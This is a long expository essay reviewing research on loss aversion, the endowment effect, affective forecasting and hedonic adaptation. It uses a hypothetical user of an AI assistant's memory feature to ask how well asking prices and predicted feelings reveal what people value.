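Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that participants misunderstand the procedure. For example, someone used to haggling may ask for more than her true minimum even when the rules make this pointless. Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing rule carefully, gave participants paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. Kahneman and colleagues had tried to exclude misunderstanding with the tokens, but the tokens were an easier test because the form stated what each one was worth, whereas a student has to work out what a mug is worth to her. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and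 Robert Sugden used methods similar to Plott and Zeiler's in 2011 and again found no reliable gap for mugs, but did find one for lottery tickets. Chapman and colleagues reanalysed five of these lotteries and found that asking prices averaged between 1.11 and 2.19 times buying prices.

The endowment effect may also depend on market experience. At a sports-card show, John List gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. In his 2003 paper, professional dealers swapped nearly half the time, as expected if ownership made no difference, while ordinary visitors swapped only about a quarter of the time. In the mug markets, however, the effect persisted among students through four or five rounds of trading. Perhaps it fades only after years of experience, or perhaps people who don't get attached to their cards are more likely to become dealers. Dealers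 also hold cards to resell them, and Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for such goods. Hardly anyone has practice selling access to an assistant's memory, so Ruth would probably answer like the visitors.

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick proposed in 2012 that people are mainly avoiding bad deals. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to a student who knows that the shop charges $6. She won't pay more than $3, but she won't sell it for less than $6 either, because that would feel like being cheated. The gap is then $3, even though she isn't attached to the mug. When Weaver and Frederick changed the market prices that people had in mind, the gap changed as well. The results from choosers can't rule this explanation out, because choosers aren't selling anything and so can't feel cheated by a low price. This is a potential problem for loss evidence, since Ruth may ask for $20 simply because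 that is what she pays for the subscription. A learner would then be picking up the company's price rather than how much she values the subscription.

Query theory explains the gap between owners' and buyers' prices by the order in which people think of reasons. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan suggested in 2007 that owners first think of reasons to keep a thing, non-owners first think of reasons to keep their money, and these first thoughts crowd out later ones. When they had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap disappeared. Chapman and colleagues cite other research that fits this account, in which people selling basketball tickets thought about the game while people buying them thought about the cost of going. This partly supports the premise that losing a thing makes people notice it again, because people who consider giving something up do think about its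 benefits. But they also neglect its drawbacks, so a seller's price reflects the benefits better than a buyer's does and the drawbacks less well.

### A gap of two or a gap of ten

The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of good. In the 2002 version of their review, Horowitz and McConnell found that asking prices averaged about twice buying prices for lottery tickets and about three times for ordinary private goods, but about ten times for health and safety and for public goods such as clean air. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt updated the review in 2014 with 76 studies. Their overall ratio was lower, a little over three, partly because they used a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few huge ratios. They too found larger gaps for goods that people don't ordinarily buy and sell.

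These differences can change the order in which people seem to value things. Suppose Ruth would pay $30 a year for the assistant's voice mode and $12 for a check of every recipe against a list of allergens. If the voice mode has the ratio of an ordinary good and the check has the ratio of a safety good, she would ask $90 to give up the voice mode and $120 to give up the check. The allergen check then ranks higher by her asking price, even though she would pay less to get it.

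Which order a system should trust depends on why the ratio is larger. If nothing can replace the check, Hanemann's explanation applies and the asking prices give the right order. But people may also name huge sums because they think the trade itself is improper, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest for public goods. A parent who refuses to sell her child's safety at any price is objecting to the question, so any figure she writes down is of little use as a measurement.

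### How large is λ?

If loss aversion does explain the gap, a learner could in principle recover an item's value by dividing its asking price by λ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 in 1992. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated it at only 1.31. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

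Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, attribute the difference to the choice of literature, the tasks used to measure λ and the versions of prospect theory fitted. Brown and colleagues drew on far more studies and used looser inclusion criteria. Only six of the 19 studies in Walasek's smaller set found significant loss aversion.

The design of the task can inflate λ. In one common design, a participant considers a series of coin tosses that could each win her $100, while the possible loss rises from $10 to $25, $50 and $100. The analyst calculates λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss she refuses. Because no loss is larger than the gain, far more of the possible answers indicate loss aversion than loss tolerance. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that someone who answered at random would get an average λ of 3.47. When they spread the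 losses evenly above and below the gain and shuffled the order, λ fell to 0.92 for bets around $6, and was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses averaging $100.

Yechiam and Zeif also reanalyzed Brown's data and found a λ of just 1.07 for bets with equal gains and losses in no particular order, according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on decision biases in language models. So the average of nearly 2 is probably due in good part to how researchers usually ask. The low figures have weaknesses too. Most of Zeif and Yechiam's bets were hypothetical, and in the experiment with real money, where λ was only 0.64, participants could lose only from an $8 balance the researchers had just given them. People may mind less about losing money they never thought of as theirs.

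| Source of λ | λ | What an asking price of $20 implies the thing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | $10.23 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | $15.27 |
| Balanced bets in Brown's data | 1.07 | $18.69 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses around $100 | 1.54 | $12.99 |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses around $6 | 0.92 | $21.74 |

An average would be of limited use even if everyone agreed on it, because people differ so much. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) measured λ in representative surveys of 3,000 people in the US and found that about half were loss tolerant. In one question, respondents could take a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount should accept only if her λ is below 0.83. Of the representative sample, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University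 of Pittsburgh. Experts who predicted the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the general population to accept. Much of the research has used students, which may be one reason loss aversion seemed almost universal.

Suppose two users each require $20 to give up the assistant's memory for a week. If one has a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 and the other a λ of 0.8, the memory is worth $10 to the first and $25 to the second. This difference can't be inferred from the prices alone, and training methods with a fixed λ, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), have the same problem.

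### People who ask a lot are not the people who would pay a lot

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, the people who are most afraid of losing a bet should have the largest gap between their selling and buying prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with 4,000 American adults. Each participant priced two lottery tickets as a seller at one end of a long survey and as a buyer at the other. One ticket gave a 50% chance of about $10 and otherwise nothing. The researchers paid participants according to randomly selected answers.

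Asking prices averaged 90% of the tickets' average payout, and buying prices averaged 68%. Of the participants, 58% asked more than they would pay, 12% named equal prices and 30% asked less. The size of the gap between a person's two prices was almost unrelated to their loss aversion. Two of the three measures of loss aversion showed no significant relationship with the gap, and the third showed a negative one, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

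Other studies have found mixed evidence that the endowment effect is related to loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam found a weak positive correlation of 0.17 between the gap in selling and buying prices for a lottery ticket and the avoidance of risky bets. An earlier study, which presented its bets in steadily worsening order, found a correlation of 0.55 using the price gap for a model car. Chapman and colleagues found hints of a positive relationship among students and among people with the highest scores on a short intelligence test. But they also cite a study of the general population in Germany that used exchanges of goods and found no relationship. Loss aversion may contribute to the endowment effect in some groups, but it can't fully explain the effect for most people.

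The two prices barely correlate, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn values from prices. Across all 4,000 people the correlation was about −0.1, so those who asked a lot for a ticket were, if anything, slightly less likely to pay a lot for one. Careless answers don't explain this, because people's prices for the first ticket predicted their prices for the second quite well when both were asking prices or both were buying prices, and the researchers corrected for the remaining error. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports a small positive correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 in published studies of students.

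One theory that fits these results, cautious utility, is based on the idea that people are unsure what things are worth to them. Someone who thinks an object may be worth anything from $2 to $5 to her will, to be safe, refuse to sell it for less than $5 or pay more than $2 for it. The gap between the two prices measures how uncertain she is. Two people can have the same upper limit and very different lower limits, which is why buying and selling prices need not correlate. If this is right, Ruth's asking price is the most that the memory might be worth to her, and it should fall after a week without the memory has made her more certain of its value.

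Taken at face value, a correlation near zero would make prices poor evidence of who values something most. If a company ranked its users by how much they would pay for a feature, and again by how much they would want for losing it, it would get two nearly unrelated rankings. It could not determine from the prices which ranking identifies the users who value the feature most.

But lottery tickets are an extreme case. A 50% chance of $10 is worth roughly the same to everyone, so most of the variation in prices comes from how people respond to risk and to the acts of buying and selling. Other goods differ much more in what they are worth to different people. Suppose that V is the variance in what a good is really worth (measured in logarithms) and that each price also contains an unrelated personal quirk with variance N. The correlation between the two prices is then:

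correlation = V / (V + N)

The correlation is 0 when V is zero, 0.5 when V equals N, and 0.9 when V is nine times N. An assistant's memory is worth a lot to Ruth and nothing to someone who only asks for synonyms, so V should be much larger for that memory than for a lottery ticket. The wide spread of asking prices in the survey of AI users is some evidence of this, but part of the spread may come from quirks, and the survey collected no buying prices. Asking the same users for both prices would settle how far the lottery result carries over.

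The correlation also concerns differences between people, which matter little if an assistant only has to rank features for Ruth and she inflates all her prices to the same degree. Some evidence suggests that such habits are stable. In the 2023 surveys, people who asked more for one ticket than they would pay for it had a 71% chance of doing the same for the other. This suggests that one person's asking prices can rank similar things reasonably well. They are less reliable for comparing a safety feature with a convenience, because the usual ratios for such goods differ by a factor of three.

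### Is loss aversion a calculation error?

If people overweight losses because they get confused, an AI learning their values should correct for it. Ryan Oprea argued that confusion is the cause in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He showed participants sets of 100 boxes with money inside. In a lottery, they received the contents of one box picked at random. In what he called a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes, with no risk.

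For example, half of the boxes might contain $16 and the other half a loss of $10. A loss-averse person may well refuse this as a lottery. As a mirror it pays exactly $3, so anyone who prefers getting nothing gives up $3, yet many participants made similar choices. On average, the apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and people who departed from the correct value in one tended to do so in the other. Oprea concluded that most of the pattern is a mistake people make when a valuation is hard to work out, and that it should not count in judgments about people's welfare.

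Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that the median participant who made no errors valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid out, and valued lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier research. People who don't understand a question tend to pick something near the middle of the scale, which in these tasks can look like the behaviour prospect theory predicts.

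Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that his result holds even among participants who made no errors if it is measured by the mean instead of the median, which he considers a poor summary of these data. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he added that he doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour but questions what it describes.

The critics have the stronger argument about size, because a design that confuses three quarters of its participants can't show how much confusion there was in simpler studies. But both sides agree that confusion can be mistaken for a preference. Anyone collecting loss evidence should therefore ask simple questions and check that people understand them. A choice between the assistant's memory and $10 is much easier to understand than a table of twenty prices.

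### A bias to remove or something people care about

Unlike Oprea, Kahneman and colleagues concluded that loss aversion is a basic feature of people's preferences, not a mistake that experience or training would correct. If they are right, an AI system that corrected for loss aversion would override what people want.

Knetsch's classroom experiment is the best evidence against treating reactions to loss as a guide to what people value. An experimenter randomly gave students either a mug or chocolate, and nearly all of them preferred whichever they had received. It is hard to believe that their real interests changed so much in a few minutes. Zeif and Yechiam's results support the same conclusion for bets. Loss aversion shrank when the questions were shuffled, so it is unlikely to reflect a deep preference.

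Other kinds of loss aversion look sensible. A tenant with just enough money for the rent has good reason to care more about losing $100 than winning $100, because the loss could cost her the flat. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It models a decision-maker who has no special dislike of losses but must avoid a catastrophe. When she makes the best long-term choices, she still gives losses more weight than gains, especially when the catastrophe is close. Ruth's strong reaction to losing the memory may similarly reflect the danger to her son. If so, dividing her asking price by 2 would remove evidence of that danger, which a careful assistant ought to take into account.

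People also make plans around what they have, and they often think they are entitled to keep it. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people will make sacrifices to resist when terms are made unfairly worse, and that courts protect people who already have something more than people who only miss out on a gain. Researchers have to study feelings rather than prices to learn whether experiencing a loss also hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If it does, the extra pain is part of people's welfare whether or not it is rational.

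The usefulness of this evidence therefore depends on the decision it informs. Suppose that newcomers value the assistant's memory at $10 and its voice mode at $12, and that everyone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). A company that can offer new users only one of these features should offer the voice mode. But for users who already have the memory, switching to the voice mode would feel like a loss of $20 and a gain of $12. For users who already have the voice mode, switching to the memory would feel like a loss of $24 and a gain of $10. Each group would protest the switch. A system that learned only from these protests would recommend keeping whichever feature users had first, and it would never learn that newcomers prefer the voice mode.

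Choosers' prices are therefore the better evidence about what to build, and owners' prices are relevant to how much compensation someone would need for a removal. It would still make sense to show Ruth both prices before acting on either. She might lower hers on learning that, as a new user, she would have paid only half as much for the memory. Or she might keep her price and explain that her son's safety now depends on the memory, which no estimate of λ could have shown.

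## Predicted and felt reactions to loss

Ruth's asking price for the assistant's memory depends partly on how she thinks a week without it would feel. Psychologists call such a prediction an affective forecast. Hers was nearly right for Monday but far too gloomy for Thursday. If most people make this mistake, it may explain some loss aversion, because they would be avoiding losses that would hurt less than they expect.

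### How forecasts go wrong

People can be wrong about whether a future feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, or how long it will last. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, reports that people are very good at predicting whether a feeling will be good or bad, but much worse at predicting its strength and duration. They often overestimate both, an error called the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, trace this bias to two main causes.

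One cause is focalism, the tendency to underestimate how much other events will occupy our thoughts. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of college football fans who overestimated both how much a win or a defeat would affect their happiness and how much they would think about the game. Their predictions were more accurate, though still not fully accurate, when they first considered what else would be on their minds that week. Similarly, Ruth pictures herself explaining the nut allergy again and again, but leaves out her bookkeeping exam and her son's birthday.

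The other cause is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of a bad event and feel better about it. This is called immune neglect, by analogy with an immune system that protects people's mood. In *Immune neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) tested this by making some rejections easier to explain away than others. In one of their six studies, 91 women at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job trying out products. They answered questions into a microphone, believing business students were listening next door. Half thought one student would decide alone, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The other half thought three students would hear relevant answers and reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed. Everyone then received a rejection letter.

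Among the 39 women whose predictions the researchers analysed, both groups had expected to be about 2 points less happy on a ten-point scale, both immediately after being turned down and ten minutes later. Their happiness fell by less than 1 point at first. Ten minutes later, the women who thought a single student had turned them down were back where they had started, while those who thought a panel had done so were 1.3 points lower. The overall test was not significant (p = 0.18), as is common with about 20 people in a group, but two of the other studies had results in the same direction. The women had not foreseen that an excuse would help, and Ruth may similarly not foresee that by Thursday she will have decided she would rather the company didn't store facts about her son.

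Forecasts can also be too low. Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food. It could explain a 1995 finding by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler that people who have not yet received an object underestimate how reluctant they will be to give it up. If a company asked newcomers how much they would miss the assistant's memory after a year, their answers could therefore be too low, even if Ruth's forecast is too high.

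### Do losses hurt as much as people expect?

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) argued in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* that people expect losses to feel much worse than they do. In their first study, 54 participants either played or watched a computer game of guessing which card suit would come top. The players started with $5 from the experimenters and were randomly assigned to finish either $4 up or $4 down. The watchers predicted how they would have felt if they had played, and expected losing $4 to change their happiness more than winning $4. Over the two minutes after the game, the players who had lost were much less unhappy than the watchers had predicted, and the winners were not significantly happier than the losers.

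If winners and losers were about equally happy, the game hardly affected anyone, so it is a poor test of whether the pain of a loss, when people feel it, is stronger than the pleasure of a gain. With only about 25 players, the study could also have missed a real difference.

The second study used a coin toss in which a student would win $5 or lose $3. In a pretest, 16 of 21 students refused to risk that much. Another 51 students received $5, predicted how they would feel after each result, and then watched the experimenter toss the coin. They expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as good as they had predicted, and at both times the losers felt considerably better than they had predicted.

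The researchers also asked the last 27 students what they would be thinking about ten minutes after the toss. Of those who later lost, about 63% had predicted disappointment and 42% had predicted thinking about still being $2 up. Afterwards, 29% mentioned disappointment and 75% mentioned the $2. This fits immune neglect well, but only 12 students in this group lost, and the two people who sorted the predictions agreed only 67% of the time about which ones expressed disappointment.

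Critics can object that the students were gambling with the experimenters' money. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to think of such gifts as their own, as the mug experiments suggest, and that these students did expect the loss to hurt. They accept that the $5 made the loss easy to rationalise, but say the students didn't expect to use that excuse. This reply defends the finding about forecasts, but it doesn't show that losses feel no worse than gains when people have no such excuse, as when they lose their own savings.

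Merkle (2020), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, studied 617 British customers of Barclays Stockbrokers who had their own money at stake. Each answered one or more of nine quarterly surveys between 2008 and 2010. They estimated their portfolio's return for the next three months and for the past three, and rated each on a seven-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good." Merkle calculated how steeply the ratings fell as losses grew and how steeply they rose as gains grew. Dividing the first slope by the second gives λ.

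In the simplest version of the analysis, λ was 7.46 / 3.54 = 2.1 for expected returns and 6.66 / 5.20 = 1.3 for experienced returns. Merkle summarises the results across all versions as about 2.2 and 1.2. The estimate for expected returns is close to the average λ of nearly 2 that Brown and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. The estimate for experienced returns is not statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no loss aversion.

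These estimates are imprecise. Only 3% of the customers invited took part, and only 173 of about 2,100 forecasts were negative, so the coefficient for expected losses depends on a few pessimists, who may also be unusually loss averse. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence intervals run from 1.40 to 2.82 for expected returns and from 0.90 to 1.66 for experienced ones. Merkle repeated the exercise with a separate sample and got 3.99 for expected returns and 1.99 for experienced ones. The gap between expectation and experience remained, but experienced losses now counted twice as much as gains. There is therefore better evidence that people overestimate how much a loss will hurt than that experienced losses affect them no more than equal gains.

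Investors who had recently lost money made better forecasts, but the improvement soon faded. It also seems hard to tell from people's choices who will suffer most. In a review of research on loss aversion, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss averse their choices were. If the same is true of AI features, the users who most strongly refuse to give up the memory may not be the ones who would feel worst without it.

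### When the loss is a household's income

In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Boyce, Wood and colleagues (2013) studied much larger losses. They compared changes in household income with changes in well-being, using annual surveys that had followed 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain. They measured income on a logarithmic scale because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich household than to a poor one, and that alone would make losses seem to affect well-being more than equal gains.

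Let g be the size of the change in log income. After adjusting for health, employment, marriage and other circumstances, the German results imply these effects on life satisfaction, in standard deviations:

gain: +0.053 × g

loss: −0.014 − 0.098 × g

When g is 1, a gain adds 0.05 and a loss subtracts 0.11, so the loss counts about twice as much. When g is 0.1, a change of about 10%, the loss counts more than four times as much, because the fixed penalty of 0.014 applies to a loss of any size. But even a household whose income falls by nearly two thirds (g = 1) loses only about 0.2 points of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In the British survey, which measured psychological distress instead, income gains had no significant effect, and a loss with g = 1 raised distress by 0.03 standard deviations.

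Boyce and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is not only a forecasting error. They studied real losses in large samples, but a fall in income often comes with other troubles that statistical controls can't fully account for. They also had no data on how bad people had expected the loss to be, so people could suffer more from a loss than they enjoy an equal gain and still overestimate the difference. Kermer and colleagues accept that losing $7,500 may hurt more than winning $10,000 pleases, but maintain that it would still hurt less than people expect.

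| Study | What people lost | Loss compared with gain, predicted | Loss compared with gain, felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kermer and colleagues, card game | $4 | Larger | No clear difference |
| Kermer and colleagues, coin toss | $3, against a gain of $5 | Larger | No evidence that it was larger |
| Merkle, main survey | Part of a portfolio's value | About 2.2 times | About 1.2 times |
| Boyce and colleagues, Germany | Household income | Not measured | About twice, for a very large change |

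The size of the loss probably explains part of the disagreement. Losing $3 hardly affects a student's week, and Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion in bets of around $6 but some when losses averaged $100. Duration probably matters too. The coin toss was over in seconds, but a household whose income has fallen notices the loss whenever a bill arrives, and some losses take years to recover from. Lasting losses may also be harder to rationalise. An investor in 2008 could tell herself that the whole market had fallen and would recover, but that thought does little to help a family that can't pay its rent.

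The researchers also measured different things. Kermer and colleagues asked about happiness in the next few minutes, Merkle about how good a return was, and Boyce and colleagues about life as a whole or symptoms of distress. None of these studies separately varied the size of the loss, how long it lasted and the excuses available, so the explanation is still a plausible guess. If it is right, losing the assistant's memory may be more like losing income than we would expect from its price, since Ruth would notice the loss again every time she opened a chat.

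### Does the question create the error?

Levine and colleagues argued that part of the impact bias comes from how psychologists ask about feelings. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. When that time comes, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about the event. The researchers would then be comparing predicted feelings about the event with reported general happiness.

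They tested this on 394 students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half of the students predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would be about his victory. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. McCain supporters, for example, predicted 3.0 and 3.1 out of 9. After the election, students who reported their general happiness turned out to have overestimated the effect of the result, while those who reported how they felt about Obama's victory had predicted their feelings well. Obama supporters in the second group were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30 with the general question and 0.89 with the specific one. In a follow-up study, at least three quarters of the students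 who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) mostly criticised the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues. They said it left out studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified others, and combined conditions that were designed to have opposite effects. They also proposed other explanations for the experiments in the same paper. Levine and colleagues responded in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). When they used Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the estimated bias for specific questions asked straight after an event rose from about zero to half a standard deviation, which was still smaller than the bias for general questions asked later.

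The two teams also disagreed about how soon after an event a reaction must be measured to count as immediate, so Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment with a newspaper story about a child's death. People who read only a summary predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, and their predictions averaged 4.9 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings as soon as they finished the story averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video before rating their feelings averaged 2.9. People had predicted their first reaction fairly well, but the feeling faded considerably within two minutes.

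Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) then separated the parts of a forecast in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*. They asked 643 students to predict how they would feel two days after learning an exam grade, and asked how they felt when that day came. All answers were on nine-point scales.

| What the students predicted | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| How strongly they would feel about the grade | 0.36 |
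| How often they would feel that way | 1.16 |
| How much the grade would affect their overall mood | 0.55 |
| How they would feel "in general" | 2.02 |

The usual general question produced by far the largest error, which supports the claim that wording inflates the bias. But the students still overestimated everything else, so wording can't explain all of it. The results of a second study, of 706 Americans around the 2016 election, were consistent with this, and the error about mood grew over the following weeks. These studies share two lead researchers with the 2012 paper, so they aren't an independent replication. But Lench and colleagues also cite another team's work on feelings about the September 11 attacks (Doré and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that people forecast the strength of their reactions to an event better than their general mood.

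### Asking people how they would feel without something

To learn how Ruth would feel without the assistant's memory, a developer should therefore ask about particular moments. "How annoyed would you be if you had to explain the allergy again?" is a better question than "How would you feel without the memory?" because Ruth can answer it without guessing about the rest of her week. The developer also needs to know how often such moments would occur, which people predict less well.

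Suppose Ruth expects to be annoyed five times a day, with an intensity of 8 out of 10 each time, but is actually annoyed twice a day, with an intensity of 7. If moments of annoyance simply add up, her forecast is 40 points a day and her experience is 14. Correcting only the frequency would lower the forecast to 16. The company could roughly estimate the frequency by counting how often the assistant used a remembered fact in its logs, although it couldn't tell from them whether Ruth would have noticed the fact's absence.

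Immune neglect probably makes people exaggerate some losses more than others, so their forecasts may put losses in the wrong order. The women who applied for the job predicted the same disappointment from two rejections, but ten minutes later one felt less bad because it was easy to explain away. Ruth might predict a reaction of 8 out of 10 to losing either the memory or the voice mode, then discover within a day that she likes typing. Underestimates could also change the order. Lench and colleagues note that people underestimate their reactions when an experience has vivid features that were missing when they made the prediction, such as the smell of baking cookies. When Ruth makes her prediction, she may not think of an evening when she has guests, a half-cooked dinner and no idea whether the assistant's recipe allowed for the allergy.

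Asking people who have already lost the thing avoids some of these problems. Coleman describes a study of patients on dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. The patients' average mood was 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, close to the 0.8 of healthy people. Healthy people, however, predicted that they would average −0.4 as patients. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to ask users who had lost its memory feature in an outage. It would be best to ask them during the outage, because memories of past feelings are unreliable too. Kidney transplant patients, for example, remembered their quality of life before the operation as much worse than they had reported at the time.

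Even an accurate report from a short trial may not predict the effect of a permanent loss. Coleman cites a study of people who had an ostomy, an operation that creates an opening in the abdomen for waste. Patients whose ostomy could be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than those whose ostomy was permanent, perhaps because people adapt better to what they can't change. If the same is true of software, Ruth might spend the trial week waiting for the memory to come back, but would start keeping a notebook if it were gone permanently.

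Ruth's forecast can be wrong about her mood and still be useful evidence of what matters to her. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents whose child died years ago. Their general mood may be much as it was before the death, with extreme distress only when they think about it, but that is no reason for them to let their other children play in traffic. Likewise, Ruth may hardly think about the missing memory on most days and still be right to fear the one day when the assistant suggests a dish with nuts. A system that replaced her forecast with her average mood that week would underrate the danger, especially if the week passed without an accident.

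## Hedonic adaptation to having and to losing

Ruth's average mood is a poor measure of the size of a loss, partly because moods recover. This hedonic adaptation happens after gains as well as losses. She has got used to having the assistant's memory, so she seldom thinks about it. If the company removed it for good, she would probably get used to being without it.

### The same loss on different days

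Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe a model that Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein published in 1999. It assumes that each person has an adaptation level, meaning the quality of circumstances that feels neutral to her, and that this level drifts towards whatever she has been experiencing. She feels good when things are above the level and bad when they are below it:

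AL_t = a × X_(t−1) + (1 − a) × AL_(t−1)

u_t = c + f(X_t − AL_t)

Here X_t is how good her circumstances are on day t, AL_t is her adaptation level, and u_t is how she feels. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast she adapts, and c is any part of the feeling that never fades. The function f turns the gap between her circumstances and her adaptation level into a feeling. Frederick and Loewenstein gave it an S shape, but the arithmetic is easier if the feeling equals the gap.

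Suppose Ruth's circumstances score 0 with the memory and −7 without it, with a = 0.25 and c = 0. On Monday her adaptation level is still 0, so the removal feels like −7. By Tuesday the level has moved a quarter of the way down, to −1.75, and she feels −5.25. The gap shrinks by a quarter every day, so n days after the removal:

u = −7 × 0.75^n

This gives −3.0 on Thursday and −1.2 on Sunday, in line with Ruth's ratings of 7 on Monday and 3 on Thursday. The assistant is as forgetful on Sunday as it was on Monday, but someone who asked Ruth only on Sunday would record a loss less than a fifth as large as Monday's.

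When the memory comes back the following Monday, Ruth's adaptation level has fallen to −6.1. The return therefore feels like +6.1, and that feeling fades too. Her bad feelings during the week add up to 24.3 points, and so do her good feelings from the return until they fade. A learner that added up all her feelings would estimate the memory's value to her as zero, because setting c to 0 makes feelings respond only to change.

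Some losses keep hurting. If R_0 is the reaction on the first day and P is the part that never fades, the reaction after n days is:

R_n = P + (R_0 − P) × (1 − a)^n

Suppose the company replaces Ruth's usual screen layout and, in a separate test, takes away her ability to search old chats. She hates the new layout at first (R_0 = 8) but gets used to it completely (P = 0). Losing search bothers her less at first (R_0 = 4), but she needs it every day, so some of the annoyance remains (P = 3).

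| Invented case, a = 0.25 | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Next Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout removed | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Search removed | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

A company that asked on the first Monday would conclude that the layout matters twice as much as the search. If it waited a week, it would conclude that the search matters nearly three times as much. It would need to ask several times to separate P from the part that fades.

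Frederick and Loewenstein also allowed for adaptation through reduced sensitivity. Ruth's adaptation level may have risen to include the memory, so she feels neutral while she has it and reacts fully when she loses it. Or she may have become less sensitive to differences of this kind, which makes f flatter. At half the sensitivity, she would rate the same removal at 3.5 instead of 7. Removing the memory can therefore reveal value hidden by a shifted adaptation level, but it can't restore lost sensitivity.

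### Which losses people recover from

The belief that people adapt to almost anything owes much to a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were above the middle of the happiness scale, but Luhmann and Intelisano point out that they were still 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which is a large difference. The study had no data on how happy anyone had been beforehand. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, note that people often wrongly cite it as showing that paraplegics are as happy as everyone else.

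Better evidence comes from panel studies, which survey the same people for many years, both before and after an event. A large German panel has asked about life satisfaction every year since 1984. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, used 15 years of its data on more than 24,000 people. Life satisfaction fell sharply among those who lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its former level even after they found new work.

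The results for other events are more encouraging. Using twenty years of the German data, Clark, Diener and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, though they found little adaptation to unemployment among men. This doesn't prove that people adapt completely, and researchers disagree about some of these events. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, for example, lists divorce and the death of a spouse alongside unemployment and disability as events with lasting effects.

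Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 313 samples totaling 65,911 people. Drawing on this and other reviews, Luhmann and Intelisano conclude that people on average adapt within a few years to marriage, childbirth and divorce, and more slowly to bereavement, while the effects of unemployment and disability last longer. People also differ greatly from these averages. Most people's life satisfaction stays fairly stable over the years, but about 20% experience a lasting rise or fall.

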